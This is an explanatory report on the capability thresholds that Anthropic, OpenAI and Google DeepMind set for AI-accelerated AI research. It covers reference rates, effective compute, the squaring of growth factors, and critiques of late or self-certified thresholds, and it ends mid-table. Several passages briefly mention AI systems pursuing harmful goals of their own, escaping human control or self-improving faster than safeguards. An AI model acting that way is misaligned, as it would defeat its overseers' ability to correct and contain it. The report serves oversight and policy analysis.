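# How past rates of AI progress set the thresholds for AI research acceleration

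## What a threshold of compressed progress says

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of them publish a safety framework, a document that sets out the severe harms the company's future models might make possible, how the company will check for the abilities behind those harms, and what protections it will add as those abilities appear. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to the survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

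The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and Anthropic (2026) still calls its own voluntary. Governments have since added requirements. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and explain in it how they define and assess their thresholds. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories are expected to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

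Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger protections. A threshold of compressed progress is unusual because it concerns the speed of AI progress, compared with past rates. A company reaches it when AI advances as far in one year as it once did in, for example, two. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold of this kind (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). Five days earlier, the non-profit evaluator METR had judged it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold.

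### Why faster research counts as a danger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined a capability threshold as a level of ability, specified beforehand, at which the company needs better safeguards because keeping the existing ones would meaningfully increase risk. One example was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. A model with that ability needed stronger protection against misuse and against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Specifying the level early gives the company time to prepare and gives outsiders a standard to hold it to.

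The consequences of crossing a threshold differ between companies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. At "High", OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases the model. At "Critical", it needs them during development, and it commits to halting further development until it has worked out what they should be. In February 2026, Anthropic loosened the link between crossing a threshold and what the company must do. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that if one careful company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), crossing the threshold for automated research still has consequences. For example, if Anthropic withholds important parts of a risk report on models that cross it, the company must obtain an outside review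 of that report.

The frameworks most often cover the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Automated research is an indirect danger, because it can produce harmful abilities before the defences against them are ready. Suppose a company needs twelve months to build defences against a dangerous ability that is eighteen months away at the usual pace of progress. The defences will be ready six months before the ability arrives. If progress doubles in speed but the defensive work does not, the ability will arrive after nine months, three months before the defences are ready.

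Anthropic says it set its threshold because AI research alone could speed up progress so much that all the other threats on its list develop very quickly. OpenAI fears that new capabilities and risks could emerge faster than its current oversight can identify and mitigate them, including risks to human control of the AI system itself. The size of the effect is uncertain. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study, reports that some economic models predict automated research could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months.

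The argument assumes that defences speed up less than the research does. That is open to doubt, because AI can help with defence too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that he expects AI systems to be among the best tools for it. But part of the work follows schedules set for people. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days. If progress doubles in speed, each of those intervals contains twice as much change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concluded that developers should slow the advance of capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. Anthropic made a similar point in its October 2026 roadmap, writing that policies against releasing dangerous models may also need to cover the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic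 Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

A threshold based on the pace of progress covers substantial acceleration that happens before full automation, the point at which AI systems can do all the work of a company's researchers. A company could instead set its threshold at full automation, but that may be too late. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before that point.

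### Why the comparison is with the past

A test score stops being a useful way to define a level of ability once models complete nearly all the tasks, because it can no longer separate a strong model from a much stronger one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. In 2025, Anthropic could rule out its research thresholds by showing that a model fell short of a simpler checkpoint, a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the lower of its two research thresholds was increasingly difficult to rule out, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

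Even a better test would leave the other difficulty, because a score measures how capable a model is and the worry here is how quickly capability increases. If two companies have models with identical scores, but one took three years to reach that score and the other took six months, only the second company's models are improving faster than its safeguards.

The past rate of progress is a natural unit for measuring speed. Safety teams, outside reviewers and legislators formed their habits at that rate, so if progress becomes twice as fast, they will have roughly half as much time for each step. Nobody has shown that they were keeping up even at the old rate. The comparison also doesn't require a list of dangerous skills, and it still works when one test replaces another.

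A threshold of compressed progress still requires tests, because someone has to measure how far the models have come. It requires two measurements, the present rate of progress and the past rate, while a test score requires only one. A rate can be measured only after time has passed, so observed pace is a lagging indicator, which appears only after the change it is meant to warn of. OpenAI uses that term for its own criterion of this type. Anthropic tries to reduce the delay by counting expected progress as well as observed progress.

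### Effective compute and the power rule

To compare rates, one needs a quantity that grows with progress. The early thresholds used one that combines two sources of improvement.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It rises as companies buy more chips and run them longer. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute buys, and it rises as researchers find better methods. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains in algorithmic efficiency since some base date. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ operations. A year later, it trains a new model with three times as many operations, using better methods that make each operation achieve what three did before. The new model's effective compute is 3 × 3 = 9 times the old one's. With the old methods, the developer would have needed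 9 × 10²⁵ operations to match the new model.

Nobody can measure effective compute directly. In 2025, Anthropic defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as the performance improvement that K times the training compute would have brought, so the figure depends on the tasks chosen. The company called the method an open research question. It had no such metric for improvements that come after the main training run, such as better prompting, and counted those in months.

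The reference period is the stretch of past time used for comparison, and the reference rate is the speed of progress during it. The pace multiple is the current rate divided by the reference rate, so a pace multiple of k means that k reference years of progress fit into one calendar year. If effective compute grows by a factor of g in each reference year, it grows by g² in two reference years and g³ in three. At a pace multiple of k, it therefore grows by a factor of gᵏ in one calendar year.

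Doubling the pace therefore squares the yearly factor g. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year brings 9-fold growth, a year at double pace brings about 81-fold growth, not 18-fold. The gap between squaring and doubling widens quickly as g rises.

| Growth in a reference year (g) | Pace multiple 1.5 | Pace multiple 2 | Pace multiple 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 8-fold | 16-fold | 64-fold |
| 9-fold | 27-fold | 81-fold | 729-fold |
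| 35-fold | about 207-fold | 1,225-fold | about 43,000-fold |

By convention, the rule counts equal multiplications as equal amounts of progress, so going from 1 unit of effective compute to 9 is as much progress as going from 9 to 81. An observed yearly growth factor G implies a pace multiple of k = log G / log g. If growth rises from 9-fold to 18-fold a year, k is log 18 / log 9, or about 1.3. The power rule does not apply to measures where steady progress adds points instead of multiplying a quantity, as on some capability indexes (single scores that combine many tests). On those measures, k multiplies the yearly gain.

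If only research speeds up and chip purchases continue as before, training compute still grows 3-fold a year. To reach 81-fold overall growth, algorithmic efficiency must then improve 27-fold a year. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithmic progress has to triple its pace for overall progress to double. Doubling researchers' output does not guarantee any particular multiple of the pace, since, as Anthropic notes, doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

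### Six blanks

Nobody could tell from an invented clause such as "We will strengthen our safeguards once AI progress is twice as fast as it used to be" whether the company has to act. To make that clear, the clause would have to specify the measure of progress, the reference period, whose models count, how many times faster progress must be, how long the faster pace must last, and what must have caused it.

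Suppose a company estimates that the effective compute of its best model grew 6-fold a year from 2019 to 2022. From 2023 to 2025 it grew 9-fold a year, with training compute and better methods each contributing a factor of 3. In the latest six months it has grown 7-fold, which would be 49-fold over a full year at the same rate.

Whether the company's six months of progress meet the threshold depends on the reference period. At the 2019–2022 rate, two years of progress amount to 36-fold growth. The company's 49-fold annual growth exceeds that, for a pace multiple of about 2.2. At the 2023–2025 rate, two years of progress amount to 81-fold growth, and the company falls well short, with a multiple of about 1.8.

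The result also depends on the length of the window. If growth in the preceding six months was an ordinary 3-fold, the total for the year is 21-fold, below both lines. New models come out at intervals, so a short window that contains a major release will show a burst, and the next window may show a lull. If a clause sets no minimum duration, the company or its critics can pick the window that suits them.

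The pace multiple also depends on how progress is measured. If the company's models used to gain 10 points a year on a battery of tests and now gain 15, the multiple on that measure is 1.5, regardless of how fast effective compute has grown. Readers may also disagree about what is supposed to double. In 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its phrase about compressing two years of progress into one could mean doubling either the progress of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and rewrote it to make clear that it meant capabilities.

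The choice of whose models to count matters most for a company that is catching up. Suppose it starts the year twelve months behind the world's best model and ends the year level with it, while the best model advances at the normal rate. The company's own models have then made two years of progress in one year. Whether the threshold has been crossed depends on whether the clause refers to the company's models or to the world's best.

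The invented clause seems to specify only the multiple, "twice", and even that can be misread. With a reference rate of 9-fold a year, twice the pace means squaring the yearly factor, which gives 81-fold growth. A reader who doubles the factor instead will set the threshold at 18-fold and conclude that it has been crossed. The multiple is also a choice. OpenAI's version refers to a fifth of the time that comparable progress took in 2024, which is a pace multiple of 5. At the same reference rate, that would mean growth of about 59,000-fold a year.

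The cause of an acceleration is the hardest thing to determine from growth figures alone. Suppose that the company bought many chips and raised its training compute 4-fold in those six months. Better methods would then account for the remaining factor of 1.75, almost exactly what they usually contribute in half a year. Spending would explain the whole acceleration, and AI would not have sped up the research at all. Anthropic's threshold excludes such a case. As Cotra (2026) paraphrases it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the faster pace must be plausibly attributable to AI automating research, rather than to growth in compute or other inputs.

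With every blank filled, the clause might read: "We will strengthen our safeguards once the effective compute of the best model we have trained grows at least 81-fold in twelve months, which is two years' growth at our 2023–2025 rate, provided that automated research plausibly accounts for most of the growth beyond 9-fold." On the figures above, the company has reached 21-fold, which is short of the threshold. If it keeps up its recent pace for another six months, it will reach 49-fold, which is still too little to cross it.

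## Anthropic's threshold and its changing reference rate, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic adopted its threshold of compressed progress in October 2024 and has reworded the definition three times since, in February, April and July 2026. The pace multiple has been 2 in every version, but the reference rate has changed. It began as a historical average with a published number and now depends partly on an estimate of how fast AI would advance without AI systems helping with the research. Anthropic still listed the July text, version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as the current version on 2 December 2026.

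| Version | In force from | Rate that progress must double | Growth in effective compute needed in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Average for early 2018 to early 2024 | About 1,000-fold |
| 2.1 and 2.2 | 31 March and 14 May 2025 | Same as 2.0 | About 1,000-fold |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | "2018 – 2024 AI progress" | No figure |
| 3.1 to 3.3 | 2 April 2026 | Rate expected without significant AI contributions | No figure; 81-fold in an example |
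| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Both that rate and the fastest extended rate observed without such contributions | No figure; 81-fold in an example |

### The 35-fold estimate of 2024

Anthropic's first policy had no threshold for AI research, but the company added one in version 2.0. It cited the danger of faster progress and the possibility that reaching the threshold would give early warning that AI would soon automate research in other fields.

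A model could reach the threshold by being able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for Anthropic, or by causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Anthropic would count acceleration as dramatic if it observed or projected that the effective compute of the world's most capable model was growing as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024.

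To estimate the average, Anthropic multiplied three yearly factors. Citing Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, it put growth in training compute for frontier models at 4.2-fold a year and growth in the algorithmic efficiency of language models at 2.8-fold. For post-training gains, such as those from better prompting, it used what it called an "informal estimate" of 3-fold. The product is about 35-fold a year.

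Two years of growth at that rate would multiply effective compute by 35², or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. The rounding makes little difference, because 1,000-fold growth in a year is a pace multiple of log 1,000 / log 35, or about 1.94, rather than 2. At that pace, effective compute would reach 1,225 times its starting level about eleven days after the year ended.

The informal estimate of post-training gains matters far more, because squaring the yearly rate also squares any error in it. If these gains were 2-fold a year, the reference rate would be about 24-fold and the threshold about 550-fold. If they were 4-fold, the rate would be 47-fold and the threshold about 2,200-fold. Anthropic had no metric for such gains, so the 1,000-fold figure was much less certain than its derivation suggests.

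The numerical test also did not specify what caused the growth. Read literally, it would have counted a year of extraordinary spending on chips, even though the threshold concerned acceleration caused by a model. Such a year was unlikely, because training compute would have had to grow about 146-fold instead of 4.2-fold if algorithms and post-training gains improved at their usual rates. If training compute had grown at its usual rate, algorithms and post-training gains would together have had to contribute about 292-fold instead of 8.4-fold, or roughly 2.7 times their normal pace on a logarithmic scale.

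### A separate level for dramatic acceleration

Five months later, Anthropic split the threshold in two. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) labeled the ability to replace an entry-level researcher "AI R&D-4" and dramatic acceleration "AI R&D-5". Version 2.0 had required the same minimum level of security for both, although Anthropic had expected to need more, especially for dramatic acceleration.

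After the split, Anthropic treated a doubling of the pace of progress (AI R&D-5) as more dangerous than the automation of a junior job (AI R&D-4). A model at AI R&D-4 needed security that could stop non-state attackers from stealing its weights. A model at AI R&D-5 needed at least the next standard, which was meant to stop state-level attackers as well. At both levels, Anthropic also expected to have to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own.

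Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the same definition of dramatic acceleration, including the reference period, the three factors and the 1,000-fold figure. The new version mainly narrowed the list of attackers that one security standard had to cover.

### The ambiguity in version 3.0

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and merged the two levels into one threshold. The new threshold covered AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic would test only for AI research. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model would cross the threshold once Anthropic determined that the model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into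 a single year". Anthropic called this a "working operationalization", meaning a provisional way to apply the threshold.

The phrase kept the old reference period, but the definition no longer included the 35-fold and 1,000-fold figures or mentioned effective compute or the world's most capable model. The 2024 definition had required the company to observe or project a certain amount of growth. Version 3.0 instead required it to judge what a model could do, even if no one had yet used the model that way.

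The looser wording fitted the new policy's approach. Anthropic wrote that AI was changing too rapidly for it to specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. It preferred to require a strong argument for safety, but acknowledged the drawback that different parties may disagree greatly about what makes a good risk assessment.

Readers soon pointed out that the threshold in version 3.0 could mean doubling AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, an ambiguity Anthropic later acknowledged. Productivity can double without progress doubling. Suppose a company's models normally gain 9-fold in effective compute each year, and AI tools then let 100 researchers do the work of 200. With no more chips than before, the company has to delay many of the extra experiments, and progress runs at only 1.3 times its old pace. Effective compute then grows about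 17-fold in the year, far short of the 81-fold that doubled progress requires. The company has crossed the threshold only if the threshold refers to researchers' productivity.

### How the fixed dates disappeared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* settled the question on 2 April 2026 in favour of aggregate capabilities. This is the stricter of the two readings when extra research effort brings less than proportional progress, as in the example above.

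The same revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, replaced the definition's reference period of 2018 to 2024 with the rate of progress that Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". Anthropic gave no reason for dropping the dates. In its public notice, it quoted the old phrase, including the dates, but discussed only the confusion between capabilities and productivity.

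Anthropic said on its website that the update did not significantly change the substance of the policy. In the policy's changelog, it repeated this but added that the new definition involved "some substantive changes" to better reflect what it had intended. The changelog's description is more accurate. The old reference rate was an average over past years, which anyone could check against published data and dispute. The new one is how fast AI would be advancing without AI's help, which Anthropic has to estimate because nobody can observe it once that help becomes significant. The estimate also depends on current conditions, such as how many chips the company can buy, so the threshold can rise or fall without any change to the policy.

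The new wording also meant that a company could meet the threshold without its models improving any faster than before. Suppose progress has been running at 9-fold a year, and a chip shortage would now cut it to 3-fold, but AI does so much of the research that progress stays at 9-fold. Since 3² = 9, the company is making two years of expected progress in one, which would meet version 3.1's requirement of doubled progress in a year.

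Versions 3.2 and 3.3, in April and May, dealt with other parts of the policy. In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) addressed this case directly. According to the changelog, the company would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI had made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic reasoned that if other factors kept slowing progress as much as AI sped it up, there could be a strong argument for expecting the trend to continue at the same pace. The company wanted the threshold to capture the onset of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve AI at an increasing speed, but admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

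The correction has a drawback in the chip-shortage example, where AI already doubles the speed of progress but the shortage hides the effect. If the shortage ended and the rate without AI returned to 9-fold, the same contribution from AI would raise growth to 81-fold. The company would have advance warning only if it had predicted the end of the shortage.

### The current definition, clause by clause

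The threshold in version 3.4 can be met without any measured acceleration if Anthropic's models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. Version 3.1 had the same test. It is much harder to meet than the 2024 test, which concerned the work of a single entry-level researcher.

The alternative is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires that Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubled rate. The 2024 definition also counted projected growth. Anthropic relied on expectation in November 2026. According to the securities filing that Zinner quoted, the company based its determination on future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

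The threshold requires the rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" to double. Anthropic does not name a test or index for measuring these capabilities, or specify whose capabilities count. In 2024, it referred to those of the world's most capable model.

The new pace must be at least double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest extended rate it has observed without them. The higher of the two therefore sets the threshold. If *e* and *f* are the yearly growth factors for the expected and observed rates, effective compute must grow by a factor of at least the larger of *e*² and *f*² in a year. The table uses invented growth figures to compare this rule with version 3.1, which used only *e*.

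| Expected growth without AI (*e*) | Fastest extended growth on record (*f*) | Threshold under 3.1 | Threshold under 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 9-fold | 81-fold |
| 9-fold | 9-fold | 81-fold | 81-fold |
| 16-fold | 9-fold | 256-fold | 256-fold |

The top row shows the chip-shortage example. The bottom row shows the opposite case, in which a company has bought so many chips that it would expect unusually fast progress even without AI's help. Its threshold rises to match, so the company doesn't mistake the effect of its spending for the effect of automated research.

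The condition about AI contributions also limits which years count toward the fastest past rate, because it excludes progress made after AI starts contributing significantly to research. Anthropic does not state when that happened or will happen, and the choice of date can raise or lower the threshold considerably.

A footnote defines "extended progress" as progress over at least three model generations. Suppose a company releases a new generation every six months, and three successive generations multiply effective compute by 2, 6 and 2. The 6-fold jump alone would amount to 36-fold growth a year, and doubling that pace would take 1,296-fold growth in a year. Over all three generations, effective compute grows 24-fold in eighteen months, or about 8.3-fold a year, and doubling that pace takes only about 69-fold growth in a year. The rule therefore prevents one exceptional release from making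 the threshold unreachably high. But Anthropic does not define a generation, and if minor updates count, three generations might cover only a few months, so a short burst could still set the record.

The threshold requires only that automation be a "plausible" cause of a substantial part of the doubling. Proving this could take a company a long time, because staff numbers and computing power usually grow as well.

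The last condition requires a doubling that, if the trend continues, "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration". Version 3.1 required only that the trend "could lead to" it. A single step up to a new, steady pace might therefore not meet the July definition, even if automation had caused all of it. This change and the addition of the second reference rate both made the threshold harder to cross.

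Anthropic calls models that cross the threshold "highly capable". If it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it commits to delaying development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also wrote that it may be sensible to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with less demanding protections.

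### The 9-fold example and the 35-fold estimate

Anthropic's example of doubled progress, in which 9-fold yearly growth becomes 81-fold, first appeared in a footnote to version 3.1. It assumes that training compute and algorithmic efficiency each contribute a factor of 3 in a baseline year. Anthropic presents the 9-fold rate only as a hypothetical baseline, so the example does not define the threshold. The rate is far below the company's 2024 estimate of 35-fold. Much of the gap comes from post-training gains, which the example does not count separately. Without them, the 2024 estimate would have been about 12-fold (4.2 × 2.8).

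Doubling the pace of progress means squaring the yearly growth factor, so a difference between reference rates becomes a larger difference between thresholds. The 2024 estimate of 35-fold growth a year leads to a threshold of 1,225-fold before rounding, about fifteen times the 81-fold threshold in the example, which uses a reference rate of 9-fold. A year of 81-fold growth is a pace multiple of 2 at a reference rate of 9-fold, but at 35-fold it is log 81 / log 35, or about 1.24, a modest acceleration. The 1,225-fold growth that would have doubled the 2018–2024 pace is more than three years of progress at 9-fold a year. Version 3.4 doesn't include an estimate to replace the 35-fold figure, so anyone applying the definition has to work out both of its reference rates first.

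## OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI's threshold is AI progress at five times its 2024 pace. Google DeepMind's threshold also refers to past progress, but doesn't include a date or a number.

OpenAI introduced its threshold in April 2025, in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. The earlier version had treated self-improvement as part of a broader category called model autonomy. OpenAI made self-improvement a separate category because of the risk of a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities".

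The wording may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. In its own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised only to "evolve" the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version, and in November the company was still rating new models High or Critical.

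### What the two levels require

At the Critical level, a model can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that the model causes a "generational model improvement" in a fifth of the calendar time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3, two early models trained to reason at length before answering, as an example of a generational improvement, and four weeks as an example of the shortened time.

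The lagging indicator concerns speed, so it could be met while people still direct the research, if AI makes them fast enough. The leading indicator could be met without that speedup, for example if a company automated all its researchers but had too few chips to run their experiments.

The lower level, High, also uses a 2024 baseline, but it is defined by how much a model helps researchers instead of by the pace of progress. A model reaches it when its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". Researchers already had AI coding tools in 2024, so the baseline includes some AI help. The baseline for researchers who joined the company later is unclear. For self-improvement, High requires stronger security controls. OpenAI says that by the time a model reaches High, the company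 must have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security needed for Critical.

OpenAI judged that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached High for self-improvement. In November 2026, it judged that GPT-6.2 Astra did, making it the first model at that level that OpenAI had released to the public, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach High. These ratings don't measure how fast OpenAI's models were improving.

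### Where four weeks could come from

If four weeks is a fifth of the time a generation took in 2024, a generation then took about 20 weeks. OpenAI doesn't show how it arrived at the figure, but readers can check it against the company's release dates. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 on 5 December. It announced o3 on 20 December and released it on 16 April 2025.

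| From | To | Gap | One fifth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full o1 | o3 announced | 15 days (2 weeks) | 3 days |
| o1 preview | o3 announced | 99 days (14 weeks) | 20 days |
| Full o1 | o3 released | 132 days (19 weeks) | 26 days |
| o1 preview | o3 released | 216 days (31 weeks) | 43 days |

Only the 132-day gap between the two full releases gives roughly four weeks, but 106 of those days fall in 2025, which makes it an odd measure of progress in 2024. Four weeks may just be a round number chosen as an illustration. The choice of dates still matters to anyone applying the rule. If OpenAI began producing a comparable improvement every 30 days, the pace multiple would be 3.3 measured against the 99-day gap, well short of the threshold, and 7.2 measured against the 216-day gap, well past it.

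Release dates are also a poor guide to how long research takes. OpenAI can't have built o3 in the 15 days after it released o1, so work on the two models must have overlapped. Companies also delay releases and training for reasons unrelated to the speed of research. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks while it secured its systems. A pause of that length would stretch a four-week generation to six weeks and lower the pace multiple from 5 to about 3.3. The indicator requires a sustained pace, so safety pauses could prevent a company from meeting it even if AI was doing research as fast as before.

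The size of a generation is equally uncertain. OpenAI's recent models include GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, and the framework has no rule for which step between them equals the step from o1 to o3. If each four-week release brought only half as much improvement as that step, the multiple would be 2.5. A capability index could settle this by expressing the step from o1 to o3 in points. OpenAI now has such an index, which its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) lists among measures of research output, but the threshold does not refer to it.

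On the Epoch Capabilities Index, frontier progress became about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, traced the change to OpenAI's models in particular. If OpenAI's pace doubled on 1 September, its average for the year would be a third higher than its spring pace. A fivefold acceleration would then mean 5 times the spring pace if the baseline is spring, about 6.7 times if it is the whole year, and 10 times if it is autumn. OpenAI's example, the step from o1 to o3, falls in the fast part of the year, which suggests the autumn baseline, the most demanding of the three.

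### The objection that the threshold comes too late

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that about three years of progress would accumulate before the lagging indicator was met. It also objected that OpenAI had not defined a generational improvement or "several months", and that the company judged its own models.

The three-year figure depends on how long "several months" is. Six months at five times the 2024 pace would bring 30 months of progress, or 2.5 years, while three months would bring 15. Both figures assume that the pace jumps to fivefold immediately. If it first climbed steadily over two months, it would average three times the 2024 pace during the climb and add six months of progress, bringing the six-month case to three years. A year-long climb would instead add three years, for a total of 5.5.

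So three years is a reasonable estimate for a sudden acceleration and a low one for a gradual acceleration, if "several" means about six. Over six months at the fivefold pace, safety teams would face 2.5 years of progress. Half a year of that would have happened anyway, so the excess is two years.

The post contrasted OpenAI's multiple of 5 with Anthropic's 2. For a sudden acceleration, the difference in accumulated progress can be small, because a full year at double pace brings two years of progress and six months at fivefold pace brings 2.5. The difference is much larger if the pace settles in between. At three times the 2024 pace, a company would make 15 years of progress in five years without meeting OpenAI's lagging indicator. Under its definition, Anthropic can also act on an acceleration it expects, while OpenAI's lagging indicator has to be observed.

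A high multiple does have the advantage of being easier to distinguish from measurement error. The uncertainty range around estimates of algorithmic progress can span a factor of three, so an apparent doubling could easily be noise, while a fivefold increase is harder to attribute to noise. A lower multiple would address the post's complaint about lateness by giving earlier warning, but it would worsen the measurement problem the post also raises, because the increase would be harder to confirm.

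The post's complaint about self-certification holds whatever the multiple is. It noted that in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluators. Under the framework, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. Because so many terms are undefined, the decision-makers have a lot of room for judgement. OpenAI may also lower its required safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, but it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

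As a replacement, the post proposed halting development once an independent body finds that models have reached a time horizon of two months, meaning that they succeed half the time at tasks that take skilled humans two months of work. This threshold would be far more precise than a "generational improvement" and would give a useful early warning of automated research, but it would set a level of ability instead of a rate of progress.

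### Whether the leading indicator would come first

One reply to the charge of lateness is that OpenAI doesn't have to wait for the lagging indicator. If progress at five times the 2024 pace requires AI that outperforms human scientists, that AI, which is the leading indicator, will appear first, and the company will have to act before the several months of faster progress begin.

OpenAI's own account of its research gives this reply some support. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A superhuman research scientist would presumably come no earlier. If "several" months means six, the fivefold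 pace would have to begin by about September 2027 for the lagging indicator to be met first.

The research described in the September post was still some way from that. People set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also expected the overall pace of progress to rise less than its counts of code and experiments. On this evidence, a fivefold pace within a year would be surprising without anything close to an automated researcher. But OpenAI could reach its March 2028 target early or late.

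Even if the order is right, the leading indicator gives early warning only of a very large acceleration. Progress could reach two or three times its 2024 pace with AI systems that are excellent engineers but mediocre scientists, and neither indicator would register it.

The leading indicator also needs a test. A model might write training code better than any human and still choose poor research directions, and the framework does not specify whether such a model is "superhuman". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on evaluations for the Critical level in biology and cybersecurity, but its self-improvement section covers only the High level, followed by "additional informational assessments". Without an agreed test, OpenAI could recognise a superhuman scientist late, perhaps only after progress had visibly accelerated.

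The lagging indicator is also hard to apply because the model must be "causing" the improvement. OpenAI found that its researchers were each running more experiments in 2026 than before, and that the increase went along with greater use of its coding agent, Codex. But the company's computing power had also grown significantly, which could explain part of the increase.

OpenAI's experience with cybersecurity gives some idea of what the halt required at Critical might look like. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it restricted work on the model to more secure systems. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the following week, and about 85 percent of the freed computing power went to other models. By November, the company had released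 GPT-6.2 Astra with a Critical rating for cybersecurity.

A shift of this kind would matter more for self-improvement, because a company that stops work on its best research model can still use the freed chips and its other models to speed up other research. The threshold refers to a single model, but the acceleration it is meant to prevent comes from the company's research as a whole.

### Google DeepMind's "historical rates"

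The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, did include a number in its lower threshold for machine-learning research. The threshold covered a model that could significantly accelerate AI research at a leading company, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. This is close to Anthropic's later standard, since that tripling would double the overall pace of progress in Anthropic's 9-fold example.

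In February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced the example with more general wording. Under that wording, a model reaches the acceleration level if its use results in AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", a phrase kept in the September 2025 version. Google DeepMind did not specify a period for the historical rates or a number for "substantially". If effective compute grew 27-fold in a year, the pace multiple would be 1.5 at a reference rate of 9-fold, but about 0.9, a slight slowdown, at Anthropic's 2024 estimate of 35-fold. An outsider could not tell from the text which rate to use or whether 1.5 was substantial.

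The September version also narrowed the threshold to models that people have already used to accelerate progress, which makes it a lagging indicator. The February version had included models that could be used to do so. A separate automation level covers models that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost. Like OpenAI's superhuman scientist, this level could be reached before any measured acceleration, and it requires no reference rate.

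The table compares the parts of each company's threshold that refer to past progress.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 (lagging indicator) | Google DeepMind, September 2025 (acceleration level) |
|---|---|---|---|
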